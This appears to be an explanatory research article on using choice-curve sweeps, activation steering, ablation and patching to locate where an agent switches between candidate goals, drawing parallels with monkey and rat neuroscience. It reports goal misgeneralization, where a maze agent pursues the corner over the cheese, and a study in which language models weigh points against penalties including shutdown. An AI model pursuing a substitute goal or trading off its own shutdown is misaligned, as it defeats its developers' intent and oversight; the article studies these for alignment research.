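# Moving an agent's switch point between goals with activation steering and ablation

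## What are a switch point, a steering vector and an ablation?

Activation steering and ablation change what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights or input. Researchers use both to find out which internal quantities a network's choices depend on. One use is to study agents whose goal is unclear because everything they did in training fits more than one goal.

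Goal misgeneralization is when an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The usual example is a mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by reward to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent still solved the mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

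In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the idea precisely. If the intended goal is the cheese and the substitute is the corner, a maze is non-distinguishing when every way of acting that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese, so the reward never penalises heading for the corner. All other mazes are distinguishing, and only they can separate the two goals. Including a few of them in training may not be enough, because training finds good behaviour only to within some tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than that tolerance, an agent that always pursues the substitute can still count as successfully trained.

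The share needed varies in practice. In a coin-collecting game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In the maze, they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

*Candidate goals* are goals that explain an agent's training behaviour equally well but would lead to different behaviour in new situations. We can never be certain that a list of candidates is complete. For example, an agent that runs to the right-hand end of a level might be trying to move right or to move towards the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to distinguish between these two goals.

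A single distinguishing test shows which way the agent goes in that one situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent from the same family, trained with cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares. It goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. For an agent like that, it makes more sense to ask at what point it switches between the two.

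### The sweep and the choice curve

A *sweep* is a series of tests in which the experimenter varies one feature step by step and holds the rest fixed. Psychologists have long done this with human observers in the "method of constant stimuli", running a block of trials at one stimulus level, another block at the next level, and so on. In the maze, the swept feature could be the number of steps to the cheese from the *decision square*, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Moving the cheese away from the decision square usually changes its distance from the corner too, so the experimenter has to take care to hold the rest fixed.

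At each level the experimenter records how often the agent chooses one of the options, or reads the probability straight from the network's output. Plotted against the swept feature, these probabilities form the *choice curve*, which psychologists call the psychometric curve. It is typically S-shaped, and a common formula for it is

P(A | x) = g + (1 − g − l) · s(k(x − t))

where P(A | x) is the probability of choosing option A when the swept feature has the value x, and s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* fits the same function, with the symbols arranged differently, to the left-or-right choices of rats.

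Suppose that option A is the corner and x is the number of steps to the cheese. The numbers that follow are invented.

The parameter t sets the position of the curve. With t = 8 and no lapses, the agent chooses the corner half the time when the cheese is eight steps away. Raising t to 10 shifts the curve two steps to the right without changing its shape, so the agent will walk farther to get the cheese.

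The slope k sets how sharply the choice depends on distance. With k = 0.5, four extra steps beyond the switch point raise the probability of choosing the corner from 50% to 88%; with k = 2, one extra step has the same effect. When k = 0, distance has no influence, so the curve is flat and there is no switch point. When k is negative, the curve falls as x grows.

The lapse rates g and l set the floor and the ceiling. If g = 0.1, the agent goes to the corner 10% of the time even when the cheese is right beside it. If l = 0.1, the agent goes to the cheese 10% of the time no matter how far away it is.

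The switch point is the value of x at which the agent chooses each option half the time, and t equals it only if the two lapse rates are equal. Otherwise it lies at

t + (1/k) · ln((0.5 − g)/(0.5 − l)).

With k = 0.5, g = 0.2 and l = 0, the measured switch point is about one step below t. An intervention that raised only the floor, g, would therefore move the measured switch point without changing t. If g rises above one half, the curve never crosses the halfway line.

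Lapses can also distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who answers 49 trials correctly at the strongest stimulus level, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the fitting procedure assumes that lapses never happen, this one trial cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560 and shifts the curve to the right. Estimating a lapse rate as well brings the slope back to 1.062. A lapse rate measured in one condition may not hold in another. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, had rats judge whether a train of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. The two lapse rates summed to 0.21 with sound alone, 0.17 with light alone and 0.06 with both. For the same reason, anyone comparing a network's choice curve before and after an intervention should fit the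 lapse rates separately in the two conditions.

Sweeps carry over to language models with little change. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave models a game in which they pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a cut in computing capacity or a shutdown, with a stated severity from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each of the eleven severities fifty times and fitted

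log-odds of choosing 3 = β₀ + β₁ · severity.

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the ratio of one choice's probability to the other's. Plotting log-odds instead of probability turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, provided there are no lapses. Here β₁ is the slope k, and the switch point is −β₀/β₁. The tests covered 48 combinations of a model with a kind of consequence, one kind being a reward of free time for picking 2. Severity or amount had a statistically significant effect in 23 combinations, and the switch point fell within the tested range in only 15. The formula can also give a switch point outside that range, but this value is extrapolated from the fitted line, and no one has observed the model switching there.

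In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the slope a model's sensitivity and the crossing point its criterion.

### Three ways to change the activations

A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input are its *activations*. In the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the relevant layer is about halfway through and has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. In a language model, the activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word) form a list of several thousand numbers. In both cases, we can treat the activations as a point h in a space with one dimension for each number, and talk about directions in that space.

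*Steering* adds a fixed vector v to the activations and lets the rest of the computation run on:

h′ = h + m · v.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write it this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, with m as the steering strength. A positive m pushes along the direction, a negative m pushes against it, and m = 0 leaves the network unchanged. The size of m is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v. Some researchers add the vector at its raw length, while others first scale it to the size of the activations, so a strength of 2 in one experiment need not match a strength of 2 in another.

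*Projecting a direction out* is a form of *ablation*, which means removing a component or direction from the activations. One first shortens or stretches v to length 1, giving u = v/‖v‖, and then subtracts whatever amount of u the activations contain:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

The product h · u is a single number, the component of the activations along u, and projection sets it to zero for every input. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a version for language models that does this at all tokens and all layers, so that later layers cannot add the direction back. Steering with a fixed m shifts all inputs equally, so it preserves their differences along u, which projection removes. If ordinary inputs all have values near 3, a value of 0 is unusual rather than neutral, and an experimenter may prefer to substitute the average.

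*Resampling*, also called activation patching, replaces activations with those that the same network computed on another input x′. One can swap the whole list, some of its components, or only the reading along one direction:

h′ = h(x) + ((h(x′) − h(x)) · u)u.

The inserted values are ones the network itself produced, unlike a steered activation with a large m, but the network may never have produced them together with the rest of the list. Resampling also allows a control. Mini and colleagues tested whether certain components carry the position of the cheese by replacing them with values from another maze. If the components carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave behaviour unchanged, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the agent elsewhere.

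For example, suppose the activations are two numbers, h = (3, 1), and v = (2, 0), so u = (1, 0). Steering with m = −1 gives (1, 1). Projecting out u gives (0, 1). Resampling along u from an input with activations (−1, 4) gives (−1, 1), and swapping in all of that input's activations gives (−1, 4).

### Where the vector comes from

The most common recipe is the difference of means. The experimenter collects inputs of two contrasting kinds, say harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

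v = (mean of h over inputs of kind 1) − (mean of h over inputs of kind 2).

A single pair of inputs can be enough to build a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method called Activation Addition, which runs the model on two prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Mini and colleagues similarly build a "cheese vector" from one maze with the cheese in it and the same maze without it. Averaging over many inputs reduces accidental differences between them, but not systematic ones. If all the harmful requests are also longer, the vector contains length as well as harm.

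The recipe yields a different vector at every layer and token position, so researchers must choose among them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that they often take the candidate whose intervention has the strongest or clearest effect. This is sensible if the aim is control, but it makes the effect weaker as evidence, because a vector chosen for changing behaviour will change it on the inputs used to make the choice.

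The alternative is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations h which of two kinds of input the network has received. It computes a score w · h + b and chooses between the two kinds by the sign of the score. Training adjusts the weights w to minimize the classifier's mistakes, and w can then serve as a steering vector.

The two recipes can give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions they give for two traits in two language models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 in three of the four cases. It was 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two kinds of example were harder to separate.

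They diverge because a probe also takes account of how the activations vary *within* each kind. If Δμ is the difference of means and Σ the within-kind covariance (a table of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together), then under standard assumptions the best probe points along

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

Suppose two activation numbers share much of their random variation, with a correlation of 0.9, but only the first differs on average between the two kinds of input. The difference of means is (1, 0). The probe points along (1, −0.9) because subtracting the second number cancels shared noise. This helps the probe tell the two kinds of input apart, but steering along it also pushes hard on the second number, which has nothing to do with the distinction.

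Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the consequence in three language models. They built a continuous family of directions running from a probe of this kind to the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text, so that none could score better merely by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was not the best probe in any of the three models, and it lay closer to the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means itself, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering.

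A direction can be readable and have no effect. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" when a probe places large weight on it but swapping its reading between inputs leaves the output almost unchanged. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a direction in one small language model carried statistically significant information about whether the model would give way on an answer, but ablating it changed nothing. A direction that tracks the cheese, or the severity of a penalty, may therefore play no role in the agent's choice, so researchers intervene on it to find out.

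Behaviour alone cannot show how an agent sets its switch point. Suppose a sweep shows that an agent abandons the cheese at eight steps. It may compute something like a value for the cheese, reduce it with distance and compare it with a value for the corner. Or it may compute no values and respond to whether cheese appears within a certain patch of the image. Both kinds of agent can produce the same choice curve with the same switch point. Now suppose a researcher identifies a direction that seems to represent how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, predicts how far strengthening it will move the switch point, and finds that the prediction is correct. She may have found what sets the switch point, or only something that can move it.

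## What shift should appear if the internal quantity drives the choice?

Predicting how far an intervention will move the switch point requires a model of how the intervention affects the choice. The simplest model assumes that steering adds a constant to the log-odds.

### An added offset

Let the log-odds of choosing A be k(x − t₀) without steering, where t₀ is the switch point and k the slope. Suppose that the steering vector adds a fixed amount a to the log-odds for each unit of steering strength m:

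log-odds of A = k(x − t₀) + a · m.

The agent chooses each option half the time when the log-odds are zero, so the new switch point is

x* = t₀ − a · m/k.

For the invented maze agent, A is the corner, x is the number of steps to the cheese, k = 0.5 and t₀ = 8. A vector that makes the cheese more attractive might lower the log-odds of going to the corner by 1 per unit of strength, so a = −1. The switch point then moves from 8 steps to 10 when m = 1, to 12 when m = 2 and to 6 when m = −1. The shift is proportional to m and reverses when m changes sign, while the slope stays at 0.5.

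The shift also depends on the slope. If k were 2, the same vector at m = 1 would move the switch point by only half a step. Raw shifts are therefore hard to compare between agents that differ in sensitivity. Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) faced this problem in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, when they stimulated many sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys. They divided each shift by the animal's threshold at that site, which is large when the curve is shallow. In the additive model, multiplying the shift by k makes the same correction and gives the push a · m, apart from its sign.

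The model rests on a linear approximation. If the later layers turn the activations h into log-odds L(h), then for a small push

L(h + m · v) ≈ L(h) + m(g · v),

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. So a = g · v, and a vector at right angles to g has no effect. For the slope to stay fixed, a must be the same at every level of the sweep.

Sadeghi and Becker used an approximation of this kind to predict how strongly different directions would steer a model. They assumed that steering changes the margin between two answers by the product of the steering strength, the cosine between the steering vector and the difference of means, and a constant. They set the constant by measuring the effect of one direction, then predicted the effects for a family of 14 directions. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 for each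 of the six combinations of concept and model. A high correlation shows that the formula ranks the directions well, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong, and in two places they were too small.

The approximation breaks down when m is large. Bigelow and colleagues, who derive the same constant offset for language models answering questions about a persona, found roughly linear effects between m = −1 and m = 1 and a tapering beyond. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe three stages in two language models: the log-odds first rise in a straight line with m, then bend, then level off. They attribute the bend to activations leaving the region that the later layers can handle, and represent this with a factor D(m) that falls from 1 towards 0 as m moves away from zero. If this factor scales the whole expression, we get

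log-odds of A = D(m) · [k(x − t₀) + a · m].

The curve becomes shallower, but the switch point is still t₀ − a · m/k, because the product is zero exactly where the bracket is zero. The slope can therefore change at high strengths even when the predicted switch point is correct.

Changing the sign of m may also not produce an equal and opposite shift. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model on the words describing one of two harmless tasks. Pushing a task down controlled the choice completely at high strengths, while pushing it up had only a small effect, so a single constant a cannot describe both.

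Finally, the effect may vary between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the average effect as the slope of the mean log-odds over seven values of m, and separately counts the inputs that steering moves the wrong way. That count matters for a sweep because averaging curves with different switch points gives a shallower curve. If the effect varies between situations with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units, the pooled curve is about 38% shallower than the individual curves, even though their slopes haven't changed. If there are enough trials, fitting each maze or prompt separately avoids this problem.

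### A changed weight

A vector could also change how much the swept feature counts. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent chooses between option A, which gives it x coins, and a rival goal with a pull of B. Its log-odds of choosing A are

0.5x − B.

With B = 4, the switch point is 8 coins. Steering could add 1.5 to the log-odds, giving 0.5x − 2.5, or it could make each coin count 60% more, giving 0.8x − 4. Either change moves the switch point to 5 coins.

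Now make the rival goal more attractive, so that B = 8:

| Pull of the rival goal | No steering | Offset of 1.5 | 60% larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 4 | 8 coins | 5 coins | 5 coins |
| B = 8 | 16 coins | 13 coins | 10 coins |

The offset lowers the switch point by three coins in both rows. The larger weight lowers it by 37.5%, which is three coins in the first row and six in the second. In general, an offset δ moves the switch point by −δ/k regardless of its starting value, whereas multiplying the weight by c divides the switch point by c. Also sweeping the rival goal therefore distinguishes the two hypotheses, which predict the same switch point in the first sweep.

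The slope also differs, at 0.5 with the offset and 0.8 with the larger weight. But a sweep usually estimates the slope less well than the switch point, and other things can change the slope. For example, multiplying the whole log-odds by 1.6 also raises the slope to 0.8 but leaves the switch point at 8. This happens if the agent becomes more consistent without valuing anything differently.

Dong and colleagues found a case where sensitivity affects the switch point. They asked language models whether using a tool was warranted and varied a score for how much the tool would help. Across the models, the score at which a model switched to "Yes" correlated almost perfectly with its criterion divided by its sensitivity (r = 0.999). Within some model families, the switch point moves towards zero as models get larger, partly because their sensitivity rises. Someone who looked only at switch points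 could mistake the effect of sensitivity for a greater willingness to act.

### Why the answer depends on the axis

Whether a shift is parallel depends on how we plot the swept feature. Suppose we plot the coin example against ln x instead of x. Multiplying x by 1.6 adds ln 1.6 to ln x, so the larger weight now moves the whole curve sideways by 0.47 without changing its shape. The added offset no longer gives a parallel shift. With B = 4, the slopes at the switch point are:

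| | Slope against x | Slope against ln x |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5 | 4 |
| Offset of 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% larger weight | 0.8 | 4 |

So a researcher who uses the logarithmic axis and expects an offset to leave the slope unchanged will draw the wrong conclusion from both interventions.

Logarithmic axes are common in research on value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) let monkeys choose between varying amounts of two juices, q_A and q_B, and fitted the choices against log(q_B/q_A). If a₀ is the fitted intercept and a₁ the slope, the monkey is indifferent when q_B/q_A is exp(−a₀/a₁). If that ratio is 3, three drops of juice B are worth one drop of juice A. An intervention that doubled the value of each drop of B would halve the ratio and move the curve sideways by log 2. On this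 axis, we should expect a change in weight to produce a parallel shift.

One should choose the axis before intervening, by plotting the unsteered log-odds against x, ln x and other candidates and keeping the axis that gives a straight line. Sometimes none does. The models that Dong and colleagues tested mostly respond to whether a tool helps at all, and hardly to how much it helps. Their "Yes" rate jumps near the middle of the scale and is flat on either side, and a simple step predicts new answers as well as the S-shaped curve does. Adding an offset to such a model raises or lowers the flat parts but leaves the jump where it was. The fitted switch point still moves, even though the model has not begun to switch at any new level of evidence.

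### What ablation should do

Ablation removes a contribution to the log-odds, so its effect depends on what that contribution was. It also depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. The table continues the coin example with B = 4 and sweeps x around an average of 8:

| What the component contributes | Replaced by zero | Replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|
| The whole term 0.5x | Flat curve, A chosen 2% of the time | Flat curve, A chosen 50% of the time |
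| A constant 1 of the rival's pull of 4 | Switch point 6, slope 0.5 | No change |
| 0.3x, while other components contribute 0.2x | Switch point 20, slope 0.2 | Switch point 8, slope 0.2 |

If the component carries all the information about the number of coins, the agent can no longer respond to that number after ablation, so the curve is flat. The height of the flat line depends on the replacement value, so we can't infer anything about the agent's goals from it.

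If the component is a constant offset, setting it to zero shifts the curve, but replacing it with its average changes nothing because the average equals the constant. A null result from mean ablation is therefore not evidence against an offset, unless the average comes from situations where the offset has other values.

If other components carry part of the information, the curve becomes shallower. If the replacement value is zero, the switch point also moves from 8 to 20. Someone who recorded only the switch point could mistake this for a large loss of interest in the coins, although the agent has lost only part of its information about how many there are.

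Steering results can turn these patterns into numbers. Steering with strength m changes the component along the vector by m‖v‖ and the log-odds by a · m. Projecting the direction out removes a component of size h · u, so if the effect is linear the log-odds should change by

−a(h · u)/‖v‖.

Suppose that a = 1.5, the vector has length 2, and the activations have a component of 4 along it at every level of the sweep. Ablation should then lower the log-odds by 3 and, with a slope of 0.5, raise the switch point by six coins. If the component grows with x, the same formula predicts how much shallower the curve will become. The researcher can therefore use the same measurement of a to make a second prediction, about ablation, before she tries it.

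The results may fit none of these patterns. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to inactivate part of the orbital cortex while mice chose between juices. The relative value of the juices changed erratically, and choices became more variable. Ballesta and colleagues attribute the extra variability to mice falling back on habits, such as repeating the previous trial's choice. A shallow curve after ablation may therefore reflect the agent's fallback strategy more than its normal way of choosing.

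Ballesta and colleagues say a curve can become shallower for three reasons: noisier information about the options, a noisier comparison between them, or interference with carrying out the choice. They argue that a noisier comparison explains their own result, because very weak stimulation flattened the curve only when it came during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. The stimulation did not change the relative value of the options or the bias towards one order of presentation.

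### Rival explanations for a shift

Suppose that the switch point moves by exactly the predicted amount and the slope stays the same. The vector may have strengthened goal A, as the researcher intended. It may also have made the agent misperceive the situation. If the agent sees x + e where there are only x coins, the log-odds become

k(x + e − t₀) = k(x − t₀) + k · e,

which is the original curve plus a constant. A lower criterion for choosing A adds a constant too, and so does a preference for whichever word, letter or movement happens to mean A.

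| Explanation | Change in the log-odds | Curve on one sweep | Test that could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger pull of goal A | Adds a constant | Parallel shift | The shift follows goal A to new responses and situations |
| Larger weight on x | Multiplies x | Shifted and steeper | The shift grows with the starting switch point |
| x looks larger by e | Adds k · e | Parallel shift | The shift is the same number of steps at every slope |
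| x looks c times as large | Multiplies x by c | Shifted and steeper | Other judgments about x change too |
| Lower criterion for A | Adds a constant | Parallel shift | The shift remains when another goal replaces A |
| Preference for one response | Adds a constant | Parallel shift, or a higher floor | The shift reverses when the options swap responses |
| General damage | Shrinks the log-odds, adds lapses | Shallower, with a smaller range | The effect does not reverse with m, and random vectors have it too |

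On a single sweep without lapses, a stronger goal, a constant error of perception, a lower criterion and a response preference all give the same curve, so more trials will not distinguish them. A larger weight on x and a proportional error of perception also give the same curve as each other.

Experiments on people and animals show that different causes can produce the same kind of shift. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, people judged whether lines were short or long. The researchers biased them with a visual illusion, by making one answer correct more often, or by paying more for one answer. All three moved the switch point, with standardised effect sizes of 0.79, 1.16 and 1.72, although only the illusion was meant to change how long the lines looked. As *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual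 adaptation* explains, choices show only where the criterion lies relative to the internal response, so moving the criterion to the left has the same effect on choices as moving the response to the right.

Lapses, which are choices that ignore the evidence, can help show which part of a decision an intervention changed. Pisupati and colleagues modeled how disrupting different parts of a rat's decision should affect its choices. In their model, biased evidence moves the curve sideways and leaves the lapse rates alone. Making one movement harder changes both lapse rates. Changing the value of one action changes only the lapses on stimuli that call for that action. They tested the last prediction by making the water reward on one side 1.5 times larger or smaller, and the lapses changed only for stimuli that called for a choice on that side. In highly trained rats that rarely lapsed, the same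 changes in reward moved the curve sideways, as biased evidence would. It is therefore harder to tell a change in value from a change in evidence when an agent performs almost perfectly.

Another way is to add conditions in which the rival explanations predict different shifts. Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, had monkeys judge whether dots moved left or right. Moving backgrounds made the dots appear to drift one way or the other, and a neutral background did not. The shift with the neutral background measures the monkey's decision bias, D, and the shift with each moving background measures D plus a perceptual bias. Subtracting the neutral shift leaves the perceptual bias. This assumes that D is the same in all conditions, so the researchers mixed the conditions from trial to trial and avoided rewarding the monkey for treating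 them differently.

In a network, one can distinguish an offset from a perceptual error by varying the slope, k. Suppose an offset of 1.5 and a perceptual error of three steps both move the switch point by three steps when k = 0.5. In a second set of situations where k = 1, the offset moves it by 1.5 steps, while the perceptual error still moves it by three. This test works only if the slope is steeper because x has a larger weight. If the whole log-odds has doubled, the offset has doubled too, and both shifts are again three steps.

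Testing for a response preference requires changing the answers. For example, asking which of two objects is smaller instead of larger, as in *The length of a piece of string*, can distinguish such a preference from a change in perception. For language models, *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that one direction moved the log-odds towards "correct" by 2.39 per unit when the answers were Yes and No, but by only 1.30 or 0.46 with lettered answers, depending on which letter meant correct. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* shows mathematically that a response bias can shift the curves for the two orders of presentation in opposite directions and make both steeper, so the slope may change too.

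Log-odds can hide general damage to the model because they reflect only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A steered model could give the two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, which have the same log-odds as 0.6 and 0.3, and put the rest on nonsense. Xu and colleagues therefore also track the total probability of the two answers. They find that this total is usually highest near m = 0 and declines as steering gets stronger in either direction. Random vectors are another control, though a random vector of the same length as the chosen one may disturb the network less. Dong and colleagues also tried random directions at strengths that changed their tool-use models' answers as much as the chosen direction did. These either left the switch point in place or made the model give one answer to everything.

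### How small a shift can a sweep detect?

A fitted switch point has a margin of error, which limits the predictions that an experiment can test. For a logistic curve without lapses, its standard error is approximately

SE(x*) ≈ (1/|k|) · √(V₀ + (x* − x̄)² · V_k),

where x̄ is roughly the centre of the tested levels, V₀ is the variance of the fitted log-odds at that centre and V_k is the variance of the fitted slope. When the switch point lies near the centre, errors in the slope hardly matter. When it lies outside the tested range, they dominate.

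Suppose a sweep has eleven levels one step apart, centred on the switch point, with 50 runs at each level and a true slope of 0.5. The standard error is then about 0.21 steps for the switch point and about 0.30 steps for the difference between a steered and an unsteered sweep. A shift has to be about 0.84 steps to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Detecting a shift half that size with the same probability takes four times as many runs. A shallower slope raises the standard error in steps, but the same offset also moves a shallower curve farther, which partly makes up for the larger error.

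A sweep can be large enough to detect a shift but too small to identify its cause. With five runs per level and each sweep centred on its own switch point, the coin agent's shift from 8 to 5 is about 3.6 times its standard error, but the difference between slopes of 0.5 and 0.8 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The researcher would be confident that steering moved the switch point but couldn't tell whether it added an offset or raised a weight.

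Dong and colleagues treat a switch point as estimable only if the slope is at least 0.15 and the standard error of the switch point is at most 2.0. Of the 39 models they ran without extended reasoning, 27 met this standard, and 21 of those had a switch point inside the tested range. In 9 of the 21, the rate of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the researchers use the switch points only for their sign and rank. The standard is loose for measuring shifts. If two independent sweeps each had a standard error of 2.0, their switch points would have to differ by about 5.5 units on a six-unit scale to be significantly different. Using the same questions with and without steering reduces the error in the measured shift, since differences between questions then largely cancel.

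Researchers often estimate these errors by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many simulated data sets. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* generated 10,000 sets of answers from the fitted curve and took the middle 95% of the estimates as the confidence interval. *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues* instead simulated answers from the observed proportion at each level. Neither method suits an experimenter who reads probabilities directly from a network's output, because repeating the same input gives the same number. Her uncertainty comes from the choice of mazes or prompts, so she should resample those.

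Krug and colleagues tested for a shift by fitting two curves that could differ only in position and checking whether they described the answers significantly better than a single curve. They found significant shifts at 16 of 28 sites in one monkey and 15 of 20 in the other. In the first monkey, the average shift was 0.010 degrees of binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images) over all sites and 0.017 over the significant ones. Predictions should be compared with the average over all sites, because selecting only significant sites tends to inflate the estimate. Forcing both curves to have the same slope makes the shift easier to estimate but assumes part of what the additive model predicts, so Krug and colleagues compared the results with fits that let the slopes differ.

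The prediction that the slope will not change needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change larger than a stated size. A non-significant difference is not enough, because the data may be too noisy to reveal a change. Dong and colleagues ran an equivalence test on four models that they had trained to imitate their own steered copies. None showed a significant change in slope. For two of them, the test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 in either direction, which is about a sixth of the original slope in one model and a third in the other. For the remaining two, the test was inconclusive.

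## What has the same test shown in animal brains?

Neuroscientists began to use shifts in choice curves as causal evidence around 1990. They knew that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular features of a scene, but an animal may not use everything its neurons respond to. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) gives the example of neurons that respond consistently to certain mismatched images in the two eyes, even though these images produce no coherent impression of depth. To find out whether an animal relies on a group of neurons, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and see whether the animal's choices change.

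### Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex

Much of this work took place in the middle temporal area, or MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions, so a weak current through an electrode mostly excites neurons that signal roughly the same direction.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, showed rhesus monkeys a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jumped about at random. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. They swept the percentage of dots moving together, and counted it as positive when the dots moved in the direction that the neurons at the electrode responded to most strongly and negative when they moved in the other,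 so an unbiased monkey switches its answer at zero.

On half the trials, a 10-microampere current ran for as long as the dots were visible. The researchers mixed stimulated and unstimulated trials in random order, so the monkey couldn't anticipate the current. The random order also means slow changes in alertness or thirst affect both curves about equally.

If the monkey judges motion from these neurons, stimulation should make it choose their preferred direction more often. The curve shifted by 7.7 percentage points of dots in one experiment and 20.1 in another. Newsome and colleagues call this shift the *equivalent visual stimulus*, the amount of real motion that would have changed the monkey's choices as much as the current did. In the additive model, it equals the size of the push divided by the slope.

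Researchers stimulated 62 brain sites in three monkeys and found significant shifts at 30, 29 of them in the predicted direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, 29 or more of the 30 would match the prediction about once in 35 million attempts.

Two findings suggest that the current did not just make the monkey want to look towards one of the lights. First, the preferred direction varied from site to site, and so did the eye movement that reported it. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey in opposite directions, matching the sites' opposite preferences. Second, the effect shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, whereas an urge to look one way should not depend on where the dots are.

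In a later experiment on a neighbouring brain area, the monkey chose among four possible answers. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* (2022) describes a site whose neurons preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating it biased judgments of rotation towards "clockwise" and judgments of sideways motion towards "rightward", so the effect matched the neurons' preference in each case.

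Newsome and colleagues had predicted the direction of the shifts but not their size, and they found no significant shift at about half the sites. In *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) partly explained why. Most MT neurons also respond to depth (binocular disparity), and some sites are much more sensitive to it than others. At one site with weak depth tuning, stimulation shifted choices by the equivalent of 38.7% of the dots and did not significantly change the slope. At a site with strong depth tuning, stimulation had no significant effect, even though the neurons there carried a strong direction signal and the dots appeared at their preferred depth.

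In two monkeys, the shift was smaller at sites with stronger depth tuning, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.52. The third monkey showed no such relationship (r = −0.025), and stimulation often worked at its strongly depth-tuned sites too. This monkey could also judge weaker motion, with an average threshold of 16.1% of the dots compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the others, perhaps because it used more of MT. When the researchers later trained one of the first two monkeys to judge depth instead, stimulation worked best at the depth-tuned sites. A site can therefore carry a clear signal that the animal ignores in one task, and animals trained on the same task may rely on different sites.

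### What the equivalent stimulus measures

Krug and colleagues, whose method of scaling shifts came up earlier, used a task that requires combining motion and depth. Two transparent surfaces of dots move in opposite directions and together look like a rotating cylinder. The cylinder's apparent direction of rotation depends on which surface is in front, so the researchers varied the binocular disparity over a range to control this.

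In one monkey, stimulating a site that preferred rightward motion and near depth increased reports of counterclockwise rotation, while stimulating a site that preferred rightward motion and far depth increased reports of clockwise rotation. A stronger signal for rightward motion could not by itself have produced both effects.

Krug and colleagues also pooled the results across sites. In the other monkey, the shift at the significant sites was 0.66 of the fitted curve's standard deviation, a measure of its width. With a shift this large, a cylinder that would otherwise get the preferred answer 50% of the time gets it about 75% of the time under stimulation. Including the sites without significant shifts lowers the 0.66 only to 0.62. Across all 48 sites in both monkeys, the median shift was 0.38, which would raise 50% to about 65%.

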